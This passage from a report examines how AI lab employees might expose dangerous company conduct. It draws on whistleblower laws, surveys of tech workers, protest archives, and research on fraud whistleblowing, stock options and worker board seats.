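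These objections have drawn some agreement from people who usually disagree about AI regulation. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that SB 53 won approval from some prominent opponents of an earlier, stricter California bill. The hardest question is still when to protect disclosure to the public. Gitau and colleagues would protect it if official channels had failed, if using them would be futile or lead to retaliation, or if the danger was serious and imminent, but they would never protect public disclosure of classified information.

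## Surveys of AI professionals and counts of tech worker protests

Whistleblower laws help only employees who notice a danger and decide to act on it. Surveys give a rough idea of how many do, and researchers have also counted protests reported in the press. Two of the main surveys date from 2019, years before the frontier labs had mass-market products, so they describe an earlier workforce.

### What British technology workers did about harmful decisions

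In February and March 2019 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,010 people in technology jobs across the UK for the think tank Doteveryone. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports that 80% of them thought companies had a responsibility to make sure their technologies didn't harm people or society. It is easier to agree with such a statement when it doesn't mention giving up profit, so support for putting that responsibility above profit may be lower.

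Ipsos also asked whether people had experienced decisions at work about a technology's design, creation or marketing that they thought "could have negative consequences for people or society". Of the whole sample, 28% said yes, compared with 59% of those who worked in AI. Their examples included addictive features, job cuts, excessive monitoring and a product that went on sale without proper testing.

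Of the 287 people who had seen a harmful decision, 51% raised it with colleagues, 47% with a manager or human resources, and 29% with an external body, while 10% did nothing. As a result of the decision, 18% left the company. Among AI workers, 59% had seen a harmful decision and 27% of those left, so about 16% of all AI workers in the survey had quit a job for this reason. Belfield cited this figure as evidence that AI staff were willing to leave.

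The 16% figure is uncertain because only 53 people in the survey had left a job over a harmful decision, and Miller and Coldicutt don't say how many respondents worked in AI. If 100 did, the 16% would be 16 people, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. Ipsos' *Technology Professionals Survey*, a technical note, describes an online panel in which the mix of jobs "fell out naturally", and gives no response rate. The sample also excluded anyone who had left technology work altogether, so the survey could have missed some departures.

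AI workers were more likely than others to name revenue and growth targets as the greatest barrier to considering the consequences of technology (23% against 15%). Yet they thought company policies were the most effective remedy, while technology workers as a whole preferred government regulation. Only 2% of the sample had the most faith in a voluntary commitment, such as a Hippocratic oath for technologists.

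### Willingness to resign over autonomous weapons

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers what they would do rather than what they had done. In September and October 2019, they emailed 3,030 people with papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey.

Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI "in the best interests of the public", from 0 for no trust to 3 for a great deal. Scientific associations scored above 2. OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft were among the more trusted technology companies, and Facebook was the least trusted American one. Respondents working in the United States gave the American military 0.73, less than half the American public's rating of 1.56.

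The surveyed researchers opposed some kinds of military work much more than others. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% opposed work on military logistics as strongly. Zhang and colleagues then asked opponents what they would do if their own organisation decided to do such work. For autonomous weapons, 42% of opponents, or 31% of all respondents, said they would resign or threaten to resign. A quarter of all respondents said they would speak out in the media or online.

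One answer in the survey covered both resigning and threatening to resign, which are very different. A threat that works makes resignation unnecessary, so even honest answers wouldn't predict how many people would leave.

Most opponents also said they would sign a petition. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) reports 4,000 signatures on Google's 2018 petition against Project Maven. Its figures imply a workforce of just under 80,000, so about 5% signed. The petition is only roughly comparable with the survey answers, because Google's workforce included many people who weren't researchers, and Maven analysed drone footage, which many people find less objectionable than a weapon that chooses its own targets.

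But people will probably do less than they say. The survey describes a decision that is certain and known to everyone. Real employees may hear rumours of a contract months after managers have signed it, and may not know what the customer will do with the software. They may also have unvested shares or a work visa to lose, and may hope that a colleague will object first.

The 31% figure is also uncertain because 83% of the researchers surveyed didn't answer. The true figure for all 3,030 could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the non-respondents would have resigned or threatened to, to 88%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, and Zhang and colleagues found no worrying sign of bias in the traits they could check. But respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had a weaker record of influential publications. The survey therefore under-represents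 prominent researchers in industry, who have the most leverage over AI companies.

### Who thinks they can change a product?

Employees who want to act may believe that someone else makes the decision. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and three colleagues studied software engineers' ethical concerns and what they felt able to do about them. The engineers saw product managers, who set a team's priorities and prepare its products for release, as the decision-makers they would have to convince.

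For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 American product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The product managers thought their job was to uphold standards that senior leaders had set. Some at larger companies assumed that another team had already checked whether a product was responsible. An engineer may therefore be waiting for a product manager who is relying on a compliance team, which is an example of the problem of many hands.

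In the survey, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what responsibility looked like was a challenge for them or their team, and 37% cited a lack of incentives. One interviewee said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". About 80% of respondents had taken at least one step towards responsible use of generative AI, but mostly an easy one. Some 47% had considered and protected data privacy, while only 14% had done adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

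Such testing was far more common where the company had a policy on generative AI. Smith and colleagues report an odds ratio of 14.4 and describe it as making the practice 14 times more likely, but an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did adversarial testing, their odds would be 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 14.4 gives a probability of about 43%, roughly nine times as high. That is still a large difference, but the policy may not have caused it, since a company that cares about safety will probably both write a policy and pay for testing.

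Many of these respondents worked in manufacturing, retail or finance and used AI tools that other companies had built. Neither this survey nor the two from 2019 was designed to sample the staff of frontier labs, who have unusual knowledge and financial stakes.

### What the protest archive counts

For what workers did collectively, the main record is the Collective Action in Tech archive, which former tech workers, union organisers and a sociologist created. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, explain how they compiled it. They searched a news database for articles in which a word such as "petition", "strike" or "walk out" appeared within 25 words of one such as "employee". They added events from organisers, reporters, news alerts and the public. An event qualifies if:

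- at least two current or recent tech workers acted together;
- their cause mattered to people with no job or financial stake in the company;
- they took it beyond their own group, whether inside or outside the company;
- management didn't start it.

These rules leave out a researcher who resigns or blows the whistle alone. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic wouldn't count unless colleagues took action in response.

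The archive held over 300 actions for 2010 to 2020, and about 500 by the time Boag and colleagues used it. Because the search was in English, the archive is heavily skewed towards the English-language press. Seven American companies, including Google, Amazon and Uber, account for 58% of the actions up to 2020. White-collar entries outnumber blue-collar ones by 1.7 to 1. About half of the white-collar entries have an "ethics" tag, compared with 9% of the blue-collar ones.

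Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found only 25 actions that directly involved AI, ten of them protests against specific corporate contracts. They sorted the 25 actions by the reason workers gave for deserving a say. Engineers and researchers mostly objected to how a company would use their work, for example in a weapon. People who label data, or whose work an algorithm controls, more often said that the system was harming them. Some workers in both groups argued that they knew the system better than their managers did. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan didn't calculate how often the workers won.

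Boag and colleagues split the archive's 139 entries with an ethics tag up to 2021 into 150 separate actions, which they classified using political scientist Gene Sharp's list of 198 methods of nonviolent protest. Letters and petitions made up 73 of the 150. Another 13 were assemblies, 11 were protest strikes and 9 were attempts to build alternative institutions such as unions. The archive contained no strike by a majority of a company's workers.

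Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it!*, separately counted worker actions, including those by people who acted alone. The count covers only actions at Google and Microsoft that American newspapers reported up to March 2025. Two people extracted 153 actions from the 11,859 articles that a search produced. Anonymous leaks made up 22% of the actions, quiet internal protests such as petitions another 22%, and lawsuits 16%.

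Most of these actions had little to do with AI safety. The largest group, 28%, were about pay, benefits and employment status. Another 16% were about diversity or discrimination, 14% about war or Israel's conduct towards Palestinians, and 10% about sexual harassment. A count of "tech worker activism" is therefore a poor measure of how often staff try to hold a company to its duty to the public.

### Did companies learn to wait?

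Reported actions at Google and Microsoft peaked in the late 2010s and then declined. Abdalla suggests that harsher treatment of protesters may have deterred them, or that newspapers may have lost interest. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Abdalla thinks it has become harder for workers to win, and so do Boag and colleagues. Boag and colleagues found that in some early cases, especially in 2017 and 2018, a vocal 1% to 3% of the workforce won its demands through public pressure. Companies then learned that they could put up with some bad press until a campaign faded if its only action was an open letter. Abdalla describes more retaliation, and contracts with clauses that bar companies from cancelling because of worker pressure. These clauses protect the company because even a manager who would like to give in can say that it no longer has the choice.

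This account is plausible, but neither study measured a success rate. Boag and colleagues chose the three campaigns they describe in detail because those campaigns had succeeded. They also warn that success is hard to score because the archive lists actions rather than whole campaigns. If one group of employees sends four letters and wins a concession after the last, while another sends one letter and gives up, half of the campaigns succeeded, but only one letter in five came just before a concession.

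Abdalla also asked current and former Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests to compare 37 kinds of action. They generally saw riskier actions as more effective, and public leaks and strikes ranked high on both risk and impact. They thought quitting in open protest achieved much more than quitting quietly, for only slightly more risk, which fits Hirschman's view of silent exit. Only five people completed a full set of comparisons, and all the participants were activists. Abdalla also argues for a more radical wing of the movement, and so is not a neutral judge of moderate tactics.

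### Scarce talent and shared culture

Belfield attributed the early successes to AI staff's scarce skills and shared culture. They attended the same conferences, published on the same free websites and had strong norms of responsibility. Belfield warned in 2020 that an influx of newcomers could make those skills less scarce and also weaken the culture, because the newcomers wouldn't have spent years at the same small conferences.

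The skills of top AI professionals seem to have become more valuable. Belfield quoted salaries of $300,000 to $500,000, including stock, for AI specialists with little or no industry experience. By 2025, OpenAI's average stock-based pay alone was about three times the upper figure. Such high pay suggests that these employees have a strong bargaining position, but it also means they have more to lose by using it.

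Ordinary technology workers have lost bargaining power. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 44 American organisers from 28 workplaces, including engineers, customer support staff and delivery workers. Some interviewees, including engineers, were out of work, some of them for well over a year. One said that a second round of layoffs made organising difficult because colleagues feared they would be laid off next. Workers on H-1B visas, which tie their immigration status to their employer, had to be careful about publicly supporting a union.

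Managers had also become tougher. One company shut down its internal Slack for several weeks after it discovered union activity. At another, the union dissolved after the company offered every employee money to leave and most accepted. Yet layoffs and dismissals had also led many of the interviewees to organise. Sum and colleagues recruited partly through organising networks, and three of the four had worked on union campaigns, so their interviewees had probably seen more conflict than most tech workers. Few of the interviewees would have had the bargaining power of a leading AI researcher.

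Boag and colleagues also question how quickly engineers can hurt a company by stopping work, although Belfield argued that software's need for constant upkeep works in their favour. If delivery drivers strike, the service stops that day, but software usually keeps running when engineers stop fixing bugs. Boag and colleagues think companies gave in to early open letters partly because they feared losing recruits to competitors. That fear weakens if every major lab accepts the same kind of work, because recruits then have no better-behaved competitor to join.

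The shared culture was always stronger on some issues than others. Researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues largely agreed about autonomous weapons, but on average they were close to neutral about surveillance and slightly in favour of military logistics. An employer could therefore avoid much of the opposition by starting with logistics. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, writes that resistance among AI workers seems to have lessened, but cites Abdalla's paper in support, so this is hardly independent confirmation. Sum and colleagues cite some evidence in the other direction, research finding that participation in social and ethical activism strongly predicts whether tech workers engage in labour organising.

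Scarce talent seems to help AI researchers win when they agree with one another and the company hasn't prepared for them, rather than being enough by itself. If it were enough, leading researchers should be winning more often now than in 2018. The available studies don't suggest that they are, although the studies measure success poorly and were published before the recent win at OpenAI that Lovely reported.

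### Quiet changes and coincidences

The British survey suggests how much the press misses. Of the workers who reported a harmful decision, 79% said the matter was then resolved to their satisfaction, and in AI 93% did. At least 135 people had gone to a manager or to human resources. If they were satisfied at the average rate, more than 100 got a satisfactory result, which is a fifth as many as all the entries in the Collective Action in Tech archive, even though the survey covered only 1,010 people.

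Many of those concerns were probably minor, and some workers may have been satisfied with an explanation even though nothing changed. Even so, many objections evidently succeed in ordinary conversations that no newspaper reports. Counts based on press reports better capture disputes that conversation failed to resolve, though selection bias probably inflates the share that workers won.

A concession that follows a protest may also have other causes. In 2018, 500 Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling face recognition to the police. Amazon suspended those sales in June 2020, after academic studies of the technology's errors, a campaign by civil rights groups and enormous street protests over the murder of George Floyd. Boag and colleagues argue that years of work by employees and others had given Amazon a ready-made response when the pressure came. That may be right, but the street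 protests might have led Amazon to suspend sales even without the employees' letter.

Microsoft's case is even harder to classify. In 2020 its employees asked it to cancel a contract with the Seattle police. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan report that the company ignored the demand but banned the use of its face recognition software a month later. Whether this was a success depends on whether a researcher counts only granted demands or any related change. The archive doesn't show whether Microsoft would have imposed the ban without the employees' request.

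## Statistical and laboratory studies of whistleblowing

A single case like Microsoft's can't show whether a company would have changed course anyway. Comparing many cases works better, but there are too few in AI. There is no known statistical study of whistleblowing at AI companies, so the best evidence comes from accounting fraud, health care, government contracting and workplace safety, where courts and regulators have records of thousands of cases. Researchers have also paid volunteers to play employers and employees in the laboratory.

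### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept only suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped those that a judge had dismissed or the company had settled for under $3 million, since companies often pay small sums to get rid of baseless claims. After further checks, 216 alleged frauds remained, including those at Enron and WorldCom. The researchers then read about 800 news items per case to work out who had first exposed the fraud.

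The company itself exposed 64 of the cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed only 10.5% and the SEC 7%, although checking companies' accounts is part of their work.

These shares depend on judgements about who exposed each fraud first. The press called Sherron Watkins the Enron whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, because the scandal was already emerging when she came forward. They also warn that an employee may have secretly tipped off whoever got the credit, in which case the 17% attributed to employees is too low.

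Employees come across evidence at work that outsiders would have to look for. Access to inside information raised a group's chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points, though this effect disappeared when the researchers gave larger frauds more weight. Much of the evidence about an unreleased AI model is inside the company, so employees are probably at least as important there as in fraud cases.

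The study could cover only frauds that somebody exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how many stay hidden. Andersen's former clients came under extra scrutiny, which made old frauds more likely to surface. Suppose investigators found fraud at 3% of those clients but at only 1% of other companies. If the two groups had been equally dishonest, normal scrutiny was catching about a third of the frauds. The researchers' actual estimate is also one-third, and they think 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The true detection rate could be lower, because extra scrutiny also misses some frauds. No comparable event has exposed one group of AI labs to much closer inspection than the rest, so nobody can make a similar estimate for dangerous practices in AI.

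### What happens after a report

Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, examined whether whistleblowers affect the outcome once regulators act. They obtained 934 complaints that employees filed with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) between 2002 and 2010, alleging that their companies had punished them for reporting financial misconduct. They then compared federal enforcement actions that involved a whistleblower with those that didn't. ASU News reported their estimates in *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017).

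| Outcome | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
| Penalties on employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

The researchers urge caution about these figures because the data are heavily skewed. Whistleblowers may also be drawn to the worst frauds, which would have brought heavy penalties anyway. An earlier draft, which JD Supra summarised, adjusted for the number and type of violations, but this can't capture everything that makes a fraud serious. The researchers also couldn't tell whether regulators had used the whistleblowers' information.

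Only 13 of the 148 whistleblower cases came before the regulators' own investigation. The others may have strengthened investigations already under way. But the researchers dated each case by the complaint to OSHA, which employees file after retaliation, so some employees had probably reported the fraud earlier. The evidence on speed is less clear. The published paper finds that regulators began proceedings sooner when a whistleblower was involved, while the earlier draft found that the whole process took ten months longer.

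A whistleblower's report may also change how a company behaves afterwards. Wilde, in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, compared companies whose employees had complained to OSHA with similar companies that had no known complaint. The study covered 317 companies with complaints from 2003 to 2010, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*. These companies misreported their finances less and avoided tax less aggressively than the others for at least two years after the complaint. Wilde attributes this to managers expecting closer scrutiny from regulators.

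Some of the improvement might have happened anyway, because employees are most likely to complain when a company is behaving at its worst. Similarly, patients see a doctor when they feel worst and often feel better a week later whatever the doctor does. The comparison with other companies removes this effect only if those companies were behaving equally badly at the start.

Many employees report to their own company instead. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX Global, which runs the companies' hotlines. About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 16% unethical or illegal business practices, 8% workplace safety and under 1% accounting.

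Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, even though a large number of reports might suggest that a company has many problems. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) gives figures from an earlier draft of their study. A company that used its reporting system one standard deviation more than average had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements. That level of use would put it in roughly the top sixth of companies if use followed a bell curve. The researchers think reports let managers fix problems before anyone sues.

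But the companies that used their hotlines most were also more profitable and tended to have stronger governance. Good managers may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, so installing a hotline at a badly run company might achieve little. The same caution applies to the internal channels that California now requires of large AI developers, and a lab that receives hardly any reports shouldn't treat that as evidence that nothing is wrong.

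### Retaliation and lost pay

In the fraud cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, 17 employees came forward under their own names, and 82% of them said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The figure is well known despite the small sample.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger group who had sued companies for defrauding the government. The whistleblowers said the company had dismissed them in more than a third of cases, harassed them in about 16%, threatened them in 10% and demoted them in 6%. They reported no retaliation in 21%. Companies had opened an internal investigation in only 6% of cases.

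The researchers also compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with colleagues of the same sex and similar age who had held similar positions at the same company. Even ten years later, the whistleblowers' annual income was $5,500 to $6,500, or 7% to 9%, lower. This probably understates the loss, because the researchers measured each person's income by the median for their neighbourhood. Someone who took a large pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. But among 89 whistleblowers with online career profiles, the average person found work within about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as their old one.

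The fear of losing a job keeps some people silent. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested this using large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the income an employee loses if dismissed. When benefits rose, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties rose too, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor staff relations.

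This is a better test than comparing people who speak up with people who don't, since the two groups may differ in courage or in what they know. According to a seminar abstract for *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, the researchers ruled out the possibility that higher benefits had caused more misconduct, and estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. No real law works that well, and the estimate extrapolates far beyond the changes in benefits they observed.

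Even if their jobs were perfectly protected, employees would have other reasons to stay silent. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes or doubt that anyone will investigate.

Workplace safety complaints are a closer match for AI safety complaints than accounting complaints are, because they concern physical danger. But an inspector can see in an afternoon that a machine has no guard, while experts may argue for months about whether a model is dangerous. Unemployment benefits would also make little difference to a researcher who stands to lose millions of dollars in unvested shares.

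### Paying people to report

Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are most relevant in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in their sample, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they controlled for other differences between industries, though health care may have differed in some way they didn't measure.

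Dey and colleagues made a better comparison, using more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. During that period, three appeals court decisions made whistleblowing more lucrative in some parts of the country. The researchers compared the change in the affected courts with the change over the same period in courts where the rules stayed the same.

The affected courts received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department's investigations grew 36.5% longer, and the share of cases it joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3%. This suggests that the extra suits were not mostly worthless, since the department should have disposed of worthless suits quickly. Larger rewards did not make employees less likely to raise the problem inside the company before suing.

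Reports about accounting show a hint of the opposite effect. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced rewards for people who bring the SEC original information. They receive 10% to 30% of the penalties if the penalties exceed $1 million. Stubben and Welch found that accounting issues made up a smaller share of internal reports afterward. Some employees may have gone straight to the SEC, but the share could also have fallen because reports on other subjects increased.

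Dey and colleagues estimate the expected reward for a False Claims Act whistleblower at about $140,000, enough to offset more than 20 years of the income loss they measured. That figure is an average, and a whistleblower whose case fails gets nothing.

Rewards would have to be far larger to work at a frontier lab. Suppose an engineer expects to lose $5 million in equity if she reports her company, and thinks the government has a one-in-four chance of winning. A 15% reward would cover her expected loss only if the company had to pay about $133 million. Percentage rewards also pay nothing when no money is recovered, and an employee whose warning prevents a catastrophe may save thousands of lives without producing a fine. A reward programme for AI would probably need to pay fixed sums for useful reports.

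### Protection and false reports in the laboratory

Field studies can't count the wrongdoing that nobody detects, but a laboratory experiment can. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, recruited 648 people, nearly all of them students at the University of Hamburg, to play a game in groups of four. One member of each group was a bystander with no decisions to make. The other three played each round as follows:

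1. The employer decides whether to break a rule. Breaking it earns the employer 50 points and costs the bystander 50 to 70.
2. The employee decides whether to report the employer, and may report an innocent one.
3. The prosecutor sees any report, but not what the employer did, and decides whether to investigate. An investigation always reveals the truth, and a guilty employer pays a fine of 60 points.
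4. The employer decides whether to dismiss the employee, who earns 40 points by keeping the job and nothing otherwise.

Some employees were more productive than a replacement would be. Others were less productive, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them. In one version of the game, employers could dismiss anyone. In another, they couldn't dismiss an employee who had filed a report, even a false one.

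| Result | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports |
|---|---|---|
| Productive employees who reported a guilty employer | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who reported a guilty employer | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
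| Wrongdoing that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

Protection increased both true and false reports. More wrongdoing nevertheless went undetected, because prosecutors ignored more of the reports they received.

The scoring explains part of the prosecutors' behaviour. Investigating a report lost them 10 points if it was true and 20 if it was false. Ignoring it lost them 20 points if it was true and nothing if it was false. Investigating therefore lost fewer points on average only if a report had more than a two-thirds chance of being true. The chance was slightly above that level without protection and below it with protection.

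False reports were only part of the explanation. In another version, employees got protection only if an investigation confirmed their report. The share of true reports rose to 76%, but prosecutors still investigated only 79% of them. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative reports are when whistleblowers have protection.

Protection didn't significantly change how often employers broke the rule in the main comparison. But when the researchers removed the employer's reason for dismissing less productive staff, employers paired with such staff broke the rule 32% of the time with protection and 50% without it.

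Employers in the game broke the rule often, but false reports cause more trouble where wrongdoing is rare. If 10 out of 100 employers were guilty and all the employees behaved like the productive ones in the experiment, a regulator would receive about 6 true reports and 13 false ones without protection, and about 9 true reports and 34 false ones with it. The regulator could detect more wrongdoing with protection, but only if it had enough competent staff to examine 43 reports instead of 19.

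Without protection, employers in the game dismissed 30% of the productive employees who filed a report, compared with 1% of those who didn't. With protection, employees faced no penalty for a false report. Real employees are probably less willing to invent complaints than the protected students were, because doing so could still harm them. An AI researcher, for example, could lose the trust of a small professional community despite legal protection. Still, the experiment supports the worry that wider legal protection could leave regulators with a backlog.

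Mechtenberg and colleagues also describe related experiments. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo studied the effects of money and social judgement, and found that financial rewards led to more whistleblowing. Their experiment left out two of the main difficulties with real rewards, because participants couldn't make false claims or suffer retaliation from the employer. Reuben and Stephenson found that people reported misbehaviour less often in groups that had formed by choice than in groups the experimenters had assigned. One likely reason is that someone known as an informer may struggle to find another group. If so, the same pressure could be strong in AI, where a few labs hire from one small pool and a researcher's next manager may be a former colleague.

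### Fraud and forecasts of catastrophe

Fraud has a legal definition, and its victims can usually point to money they have lost. The findings on fraud should apply fairly well to some AI cases. The hypothetical engineer who can prove that her company lied about its shortened tests is in much the same position as an accountant who finds false entries in the books.

They apply much less well to a researcher who thinks that the next model has a 5% chance of escaping human control. There may be no law against taking that risk, nobody has yet suffered a loss, and equally qualified colleagues may put the chance at 0.1%. Releasing the model without incident would not settle the disagreement, because even with a 5% risk, nothing would go wrong 95% of the time.

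Researchers would therefore struggle even to classify such reports. Dyck and colleagues could treat a settlement of $3 million as a sign that an accusation was serious, but a disputed forecast has no equivalent. Regulators face the same difficulty, since they can't use earlier warnings to learn whose judgement to trust. They may come to ignore forecasts, as the prosecutors in Hamburg ignored some reports. If a company has stated in advance which test results would stop a release, an employee can report a broken promise instead of a personal estimate.

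### Stock options and silence

The research on employee stock options is the most relevant to frontier labs, where staff hold far more equity than employees in the older studies did. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether companies that falsify their accounts give ordinary employees more options. Options give employees a reason to keep quiet, because exposing the fraud would probably lower the share price.

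Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016) describes a sample of 784 cases of alleged misreporting at 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. The researchers compared these companies with others that faced no such allegation, and with themselves in years when they weren't misreporting. In both comparisons, companies granted more stock options while misreporting, and Fortune (2017) puts the increase at 14%. Misreporting companies that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistleblowing allegations.

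The results fit the idea that managers used options to buy silence, but they don't prove it. In a published reply, Sloan calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and says more research is needed to rule out other explanations. For example, a company that is short of cash may pay its staff in options and also falsify its accounts to reassure investors. Its staff may stay silent because they know nothing about the fraud.

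Options might also tempt employees to take part in misconduct. *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies manipulated their earnings more when they paid ordinary employees more in options. They did this mainly through business decisions, which could include discounts that bring sales forward, rather than accounting choices. The link was weaker at closely monitored companies, and neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained it. At an AI lab, the equivalent would be staff who cut testing short to launch a model before a share sale.

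The conference paper *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* points out that stock pay could also encourage executives to report fraud, since long-term shareholders benefit if someone stops it before it spirals out of control. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that ownership had this effect on ordinary employees. They counted employees among the groups with money at risk if the average employee at their company held options worth more than $6,699, which put the company in the top quarter. Having money at risk still didn't help to explain who exposed fraud.

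An employee who speaks up can immediately lose a lot of money on company stock. According to *Whistle blowing target firm characteristics and economic consequences* (Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, 2010), a company's shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around a public allegation, and by 7.3% if the allegation concerned manipulated earnings. At Anthropic's offering price, a 2.8% fall would cost the average employee about $1.3 million, and an employee with $10 million of stock would lose $280,000. Colleagues would lose money too, which gives them a reason to resent the whistleblower.

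Two employees with the same number of options can lose quite different proportions of their gains when the share price falls. Suppose an accusation lowers a lab's share price from $100 to $90. For an early employee who can buy at $3, the gain on each option falls from $97 to $87, or about 10%. For a recent hire who can buy at $80, it falls from $20 to $10, or by half. The early employee is also more likely to have sold some shares already and to be able to live on the proceeds. The pressure to stay silent may therefore be greatest for new staff, who have the least savings and often do the testing themselves.

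Equity pay gives an employee who finds a problem an incentive to stay silent, whether or not the lab's managers intend it. The managers have an innocent reason to pay in equity, since their rivals do the same.

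## Whether ownership and worker board seats change company conduct

Employees who own valuable shares have a reason to stay silent, so it would help if a company's structure made it careful. Giving workers seats on the board might do this, and so might giving control to owners who are less interested in profit. There are too few AI companies to test either change, but researchers have studied both in industries with thousands of companies.

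### Worker directors in Germany and Finland

Codetermination is workers' legal right to elect some members of their company's board. In Germany, these members sit on the supervisory board, which oversees the company's executives and sets their pay. Until 1994, even small German stock corporations generally had to give workers a third of the seats. A reform that August exempted new corporations with fewer than 500 employees, while slightly older corporations had to keep their worker directors.

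Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, compared corporations from just before the cut-off with those from just after it. A company's age might also affect what it pays, so they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed. If, for example, older companies paid 3% more than newer ones in both groups, worker directors would explain none of the gap.

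Worker directors had no effect on wages. In the German data, companies with worker directors had 40% to 50% more capital, such as buildings and machinery, in the long run. This runs counter to an old fear, described in VoxEU's *Worker representation, worker welfare and firm performance*, that investors would put less money into such companies because they expected the workers to capture the returns. In an earlier draft, Jäger and colleagues found no clear effect on profitability, debt or the cost of borrowing.

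These results are good evidence against the claim that worker directors would ruin a company, but they don't show that worker directors protect the public. The study measured pay and investment, not pollution or dangerous products, and directors with a third of the seats can be outvoted two to one. At a frontier lab, extra investment would probably mean more data centres and larger training runs, which many worried researchers want to slow down.

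Scholz and Vitols (2019), in *Board-level codetermination*, found that German listed companies with stronger codetermination (worker representation on the board) were more likely to set concrete targets for cutting emissions. This is only a correlation, and it does not show whether the companies actually cut emissions.

Finland's 1991 reform, which was mainly about communication, gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025) found that this raised labour productivity, which fits the idea that managers and workers shared more information. Companies also dismissed fewer people during that period's recession. But workers didn't quit any less often, although Hirschman's theory suggests that people with a voice should be less inclined to leave.

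A director elected by the staff could bring an AI lab's board important information that executives had left out. For example, suppose a team tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and cut the testing from 400 hours to 90. If executives didn't tell the board, the director might hear about it from the testers. One dissenting vote would change little, though, if the board already knew and wanted to release the model anyway. The staff might not want their director to dissent either, since a delay could lower the value of their shares.

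### Private equity and deaths in nursing homes

The best evidence that ownership can harm people comes from American nursing homes. Private equity funds buy companies largely with borrowed money and usually sell them within three to seven years. Fund managers typically keep 20% of the profit, so they have an unusually strong incentive to raise a company's value quickly.

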